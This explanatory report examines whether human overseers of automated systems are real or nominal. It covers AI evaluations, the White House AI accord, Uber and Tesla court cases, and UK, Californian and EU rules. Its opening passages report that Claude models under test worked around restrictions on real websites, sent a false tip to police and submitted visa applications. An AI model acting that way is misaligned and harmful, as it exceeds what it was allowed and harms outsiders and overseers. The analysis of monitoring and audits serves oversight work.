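The staff who ran the tests were responsible for watching them. They presumably made the same mistake as the models and took the real targets for imitations. An overseer who thinks nothing real is at stake has little reason to watch a test live instead of waiting for the score. The missing condition here was information, and a more attentive person looking only at the scores would not have done much better.

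On October 9, Anthropic published a second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal. In one case from July, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

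OpenAI recognised the problem with its flattering ChatGPT update within about three days. Much of the difference must come from who could see the fault. Hundreds of millions of people were reading ChatGPT's answers, and many complained in public. In an internal test, only Anthropic's staff could see what a model was doing, apart from whoever received a strange message from it and probably took it for spam. So the company's own reviewers matter far more for a test than for a public product.

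A test can produce thousands of records, and reading a sample is unlikely to turn up a rare event. Suppose that four records out of a large number contain a serious incident and that staff read a random share *s* of them all. The chance that they open at least one of the four is

1 − (1 − *s*)⁴.

If they read 1% of the records, they have about a 4% chance of finding such a case, and if they read 10%, the chance is 34%. To find these cases reliably, a company has to search all the records with software or check before the test that the machines can't reach the outside world. The second method is much cheaper, and one competent person can do it.

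Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This changes the system, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a new title, team or set of duties for the people who watch its tests. The suspension should work well if someone verifies that the connection is off, since a model without a connection can't break into anything outside. The original incidents happened because a connection existed that should not have.

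The measure applies only to evaluations, so it doesn't cover the unintended actions that happened while Anthropic's own staff were using Claude for their work. Anthropic will also learn less about how its models behave on the live web, where customers will use them. A test that is safer for outsiders may therefore miss a fault that appears after release, so Anthropic will need another way to find it, such as realistic copies of websites.

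Anthropic took the blame as a company, and no individual appears to have faced public criticism for the misconfiguration. As a study of alignment, the assessment focuses on the models' recklessness. But a reckless model in a sealed environment harms nobody outside it, so the people and procedures meant to seal the environment deserve at least as much attention.

The government's response went further than the company's. A Claude model under test had also submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This prompted the White House's AI task force to take its first action, which was to tell the laboratories to report such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A duty to report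 gives companies a reason to look for incidents sooner, as long as they expect more trouble for hiding one than for finding it, but it doesn't help anyone notice one.

### What the White House accord asks for

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies had already promised to add overseers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By then, SpaceX, xAI's parent, had replaced xAI on the list of companies.

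Mascellino describes four layers of control in the accord. They fit together with the December dates as follows:

| Layer | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use; keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
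| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Whether a company could comply by renaming an existing team depends on which wording applies. In its December statement, the White House asks for an internal team "to monitor model safety". Almost any existing safety team does that, so a new name, or even the old one, would seem to be enough. Under the more specific September accord, the internal team has to check whether the controls work, and the board committee hears separately from the people who run them. If a company gave the job to the team that already runs its controls, that team would be checking its own work.

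OpenAI's Preparedness team designs and runs many of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. The team could meet the December wording tomorrow under any title, but OpenAI would need other people to check whether those tests catch what they should. Since early 2024, Anthropic has had an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose task is to look for weaknesses in the company's own alignment methods and evaluations. This is close to what the accord describes, so Anthropic could reasonably count the team without renaming it, though the team would also have to check mundane matters such as whether a test machine is connected to the internet.

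The published terms set no minimum size or budget for the team and don't give it the power to stop a release or a test. A company could appoint three people, let them write reports and still comply with the accord. OpenAI already has a board committee that can delay launches, so reports from such a team there might at least reach someone who could act on them.

Nobody outside the companies has formal power to reject a renamed team either. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The external auditors are the people most likely to notice a team that exists only in name, but the companies will choose and presumably pay them.

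An auditor could ask for a list of the faults the team has found, with the date of each and what the company did about it. She could also plant a harmless fault in a test environment, such as an open connection to a dummy website, and compare how long the team takes to report it with the two months it took for the false police tip.

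## How the law treats the title of a human overseer

Judges and regulators can disregard a job title. Under the White House accord, nobody outside the companies has that power. Whether a title affects who is liable depends on the kind of liability. A criminal court decides whether a person or company committed an offence and can't divide guilt between parties, while a civil jury can divide damages between them by percentage. Regulatory duties apply before anything goes wrong. For example, a company may have to train its overseers, and could be fined or lose its permit if it doesn't.

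A company rarely changes an overseer's legal duties or liability by inventing a new title. Rafaela Vasquez was prosecuted after the Uber crash because she was at the wheel and had to watch the road, and she would have had the same duty as a "mission specialist". A legislature, however, can create a category that moves liability from a person to a company.

### Human review that was only symbolic

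On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, records that the Uber drivers had worked in the UK. Uber had accused some of them of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which ended their work on the app. They wanted to know how software had contributed to the decision.

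The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. These rules don't apply if a person really makes the decision. Uber argued that people had, saying that members of its Risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud.

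The court asked whether this review was meaningful, and according to WageIndicator, Uber had not shown that it was much more than "purely symbolic". The court also had no examples or figures showing that drivers got their accounts back after a warning and a temporary block. If the team had cleared one in five of the drivers the software flagged, that would have been good evidence that its members could disagree with the software. If they had never cleared anyone, either the software was always right or nobody was really checking.

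Guidelines from European data protection authorities set a similar test. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This test covers authority, skill and information, which are three of the six conditions of oversight. It made no difference that Uber's reviewers had a team name and an office.

The court held that Uber had wrongly refused information to three drivers, but that a fourth had not sufficiently proved such a refusal, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. In the Ola case, drivers asked about "fraud probability scores", earning profiles and the allocation of rides, and the court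 treated the scores, among other things, as automated decisions.

These rulings gave drivers a right to information, not compensation, and they don't settle who pays after a crash. But they required Uber to prove that its human oversight was real, which matters because only Uber knew how often its reviewers had overruled the software.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

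In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. If the first two sums, which total $42.6 million, are Tesla's 33% share, the jury put the full loss at about $129 million. Tesla owed far more than a third of the victims' losses because punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct.

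McGee was legally the driver, and Autopilot required him to watch the road. The jury could therefore hold him mostly responsible and Tesla partly responsible. In Vasquez's criminal case, no court could assign Uber a percentage of the blame.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, also told the jury that using the word "Autopilot" at all showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The verdict doesn't show how much weight jurors gave this argument.

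In 2024 Tesla renamed its more advanced driver-assistance software from "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The new name identifies the driver as an overseer. It may help Tesla in future civil cases, because a driver will find it harder to claim that the company hid the need to pay attention. It doesn't change the driver's duty, and it probably does little to help drivers stay attentive.

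Renaming the system also can't resolve a complaint about the car's design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups object that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". So the dispute is partly about what the car lacked. If the word "Supervised" shifts blame to drivers without helping them catch errors, it brings them closer to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. McGee is a poor example of one, because he could have left the phone on the floor.

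Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A limit based on Tesla's $42.6 million in compensatory damages would cut the total to about $170 million. The appeal appears to be pending as of early December.

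### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a category, the "user-in-charge", that protects the person in the car from criminal liability. A person qualifies if the government has authorised the car to drive itself with a user-in-charge aboard, the self-driving feature is on, and the person is in a position to take control but isn't controlling the car. If the car then runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence.

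This immunity has four exceptions:

- The car has asked the person to take over, and the time allowed for doing so has run out.
- The person has left the car parked or stopped illegally.
- The car has used a road without paying a toll or charge.
- The person has deliberately tampered with the equipment, or knows that someone else has, so that the car drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

The user-in-charge still counts as the driver for other purposes. They must have a licence, stay sober and awake, and remain in the driving seat. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that they don't have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but not a phone. The immunity still applies if the car hands back control just before a crash that a careful driver couldn't have avoided.

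The Act doesn't specify how long a person has to take over. The department points to an international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, which allows at least 10 seconds. Vasquez had 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact. But she wouldn't have qualified as a user-in-charge, because the government is meant to authorise only cars that can drive safely without anyone monitoring them, and the car Uber was testing couldn't. A company therefore can't give its safety drivers immunity by renaming them.

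In court, the person must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time for taking over had not run out. They will probably depend on the car's records to do so. The department expects cars to record when they start and stop driving themselves, so the rules on access to those records will affect how much the immunity protects people.

For journeys with nobody in charge, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for licensed operators with "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems". Remote staff at Cruise, Tesla and Waymo waited for requests. A British operator could organise the work that way, but because its responsibility includes detection, it would also need some way to find problems that the car hasn't noticed. A separate licence-holder, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives, though one company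 may hold both roles.

The department expects some operators to contract out their remote staff, but says the operator will keep ultimate legal responsibility. Moving overseers to an outside firm, as TikTok did with moderators, would therefore not transfer that responsibility. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle "without driver or licensed oversight".

In civil claims, by contrast, the insurer pays the victim if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove whether a remote assistant, a programmer or a manager made the mistake.

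Little of this applies yet. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026, but according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), full implementation, including the authorisation of cars, is not expected until the second half of 2027.

Britain will restrict the names of driving software sooner. From January 7, 2027, companies marketing to UK users may use "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and five similar terms only for vehicles that are officially listed or authorised as able to drive themselves, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" includes "self-driving", and adding "(Supervised)" doesn't seem to exempt it. "Autopilot" isn't on the list, but a separate offence covers marketing that is likely to make people think an unauthorised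 car can drive itself.

### California's remote drivers and remote assistants

California's rules mostly concern regulatory duties. In 2018 the state had one category for remote staff, the "remote operator", who monitored the car and might also be able to drive it, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Order to Adopt*. On April 28, 2026, it adopted new rules that divide the job in two. The requirements below come from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services:

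| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Does some or all of the driving in real time | Gives the car information, advice or new goals |
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Valid licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
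| Fatigue | Company must assess and reduce the risk | No requirement |
| Training | Certified for each type of task | Certified for each type of request |
| Power to stop the car | Required | Required |

The definition of a remote assistant excludes remote driving. A Tesla operator who steers a car around a fence at 8 mph would be a remote driver in California, whatever Tesla called the job. The Waymo agent who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin would be a remote assistant. Waymo's tool for moving a stranded car to the shoulder at 2 mph is harder to classify, because the agent prompts the movement but the steering angles are fixed.

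California also defines a test driver as someone who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road and can take over immediately. Tesla's first safety monitors in Austin sat on the passenger side, so they wouldn't have qualified. A company that tested cars that way in California would need a driverless permit.

A company also can't avoid California's rules by putting someone behind the wheel. The state counts a car as autonomous if it is capable of Level 3, 4 or 5 driving or designed with that goal, and the DMV can use demonstrations and media reports to decide. Electrek had suggested that the same move, shifting monitors to the driver's seat, could let Tesla avoid Texas's Senate Bill 2807.

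Since July 1, 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). This puts the violation on the company's record instead of blaming a remote worker. But the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the notices carry no set penalties, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

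Before 2026, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also restrict the company's fleet, hours or area, or order it to put a test driver back in the car under certain conditions. An order to bring back test drivers during school hours would have been a fitting response to Waymo's trouble with school buses.

One of the most useful new rules applies regardless of job title. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold in one case, according to the committee. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation. A company can't meet this requirement by renaming a job, and anyone can check the response time by timing a call.

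### What the EU requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets out what overseers of "high-risk" AI systems must be able to do. Article 14 applies to the companies that develop the systems. They must design them so that the people assigned to oversight can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
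- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system, with a button or something similar.

For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

Article 26 applies to the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. They must monitor the systems and suspend the use of any that they have reason to think poses a serious risk.

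The two articles cover information, skill and authority well, but they do less for attention, because knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded. Neither article expressly mentions time or independence, although "support" might include enough staff to allow a proper review. The overseer's title is irrelevant, so a company that called her a "tactician" would still have to show that she could overrule the system.

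The articles would apply to few of the overseers in the cases from Uber to Anthropic. Ordinary content moderation and general chatbots aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules. But the list includes AI that decides whether to end people's work, so it would probably cover Uber's system for deactivating drivers. The law would then require the Kraków team to have real competence and authority. Under the GDPR, the team's weak review only meant that Uber couldn't use it as a defence.

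These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Articles 14 and 26 now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, to those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). From December 2, 2026, the same law also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. The ban, which responds to images like Grok's, therefore starts a year before the EU's first rules on overseers.

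### Can a company choose the lightest category?

When the rules don't say who is responsible, the employee nearest the crash is the easiest to blame. Clear categories can put duties on the company instead. A British operator will have to detect problems on its journeys, and a Californian company has to train its remote assistants. The FTC's order on Meta goes further by making the chief executive certify compliance personally, so he can't pass that duty to a renamed team.

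The opposing view is that companies will choose whichever category has the fewest duties. California gives them a reason to, since a remote assistant there needs no permit, clean record or fatigue assessment. A remote assistant for a heavy truck doesn't need a truck licence either. The 2018 rules required a licence of the proper class for the vehicle, although California didn't then allow driverless trucks. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records that the department changed the definitions of both categories to match SAE's after the industry objected to its draft.

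SAE's distinction depends on what people do, so a company that wants to avoid the permit must actually stop its remote staff from driving. That change in duties may well make the cars safer, given Tesla's five crashes under remote control. But some remote assistants' answers matter as much to safety as a remote driver's control of the car. The British government says that remote assistance "should not be safety critical", yet it lists identifying objects as an example, which is close to what the agent in Austin got wrong.

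Stricter entry requirements wouldn't necessarily have prevented that mistake. A clean driving record doesn't help anyone interpret a poor picture, though a fatigue assessment might. Knowing how often assistants are wrong would be more useful, but California doesn't ask for this. The state has also stopped requiring companies to report every "disengagement", including times when a test driver took over as a precaution. Companies now report only takeovers after a system failure. The DMV considered the old figures uninformative, and they were hard to compare between companies, but they were one of the few public records of overseers stepping in.

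Driver assistance, in which the customer is the overseer, is the least demanding category for a carmaker. The company needs no licensed operator or trained remote staff, and the customer is responsible for traffic offences. Benavides shows that the company can still owe a great deal in civil damages. Britain's marketing rules also prevent a company that leaves the driving to its customers from advertising the car as self-driving.

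The choice of category would matter less if companies had to prove that their overseers had some effect, as Uber had to in Amsterdam. A regulator could ask Waymo or Tesla how often a remote assistant's answer changed what the car was about to do, and how often that answer was wrong. Both companies declined to give Senator Markey much of this information, but a regulator that issues permits can withhold them until the companies answer.
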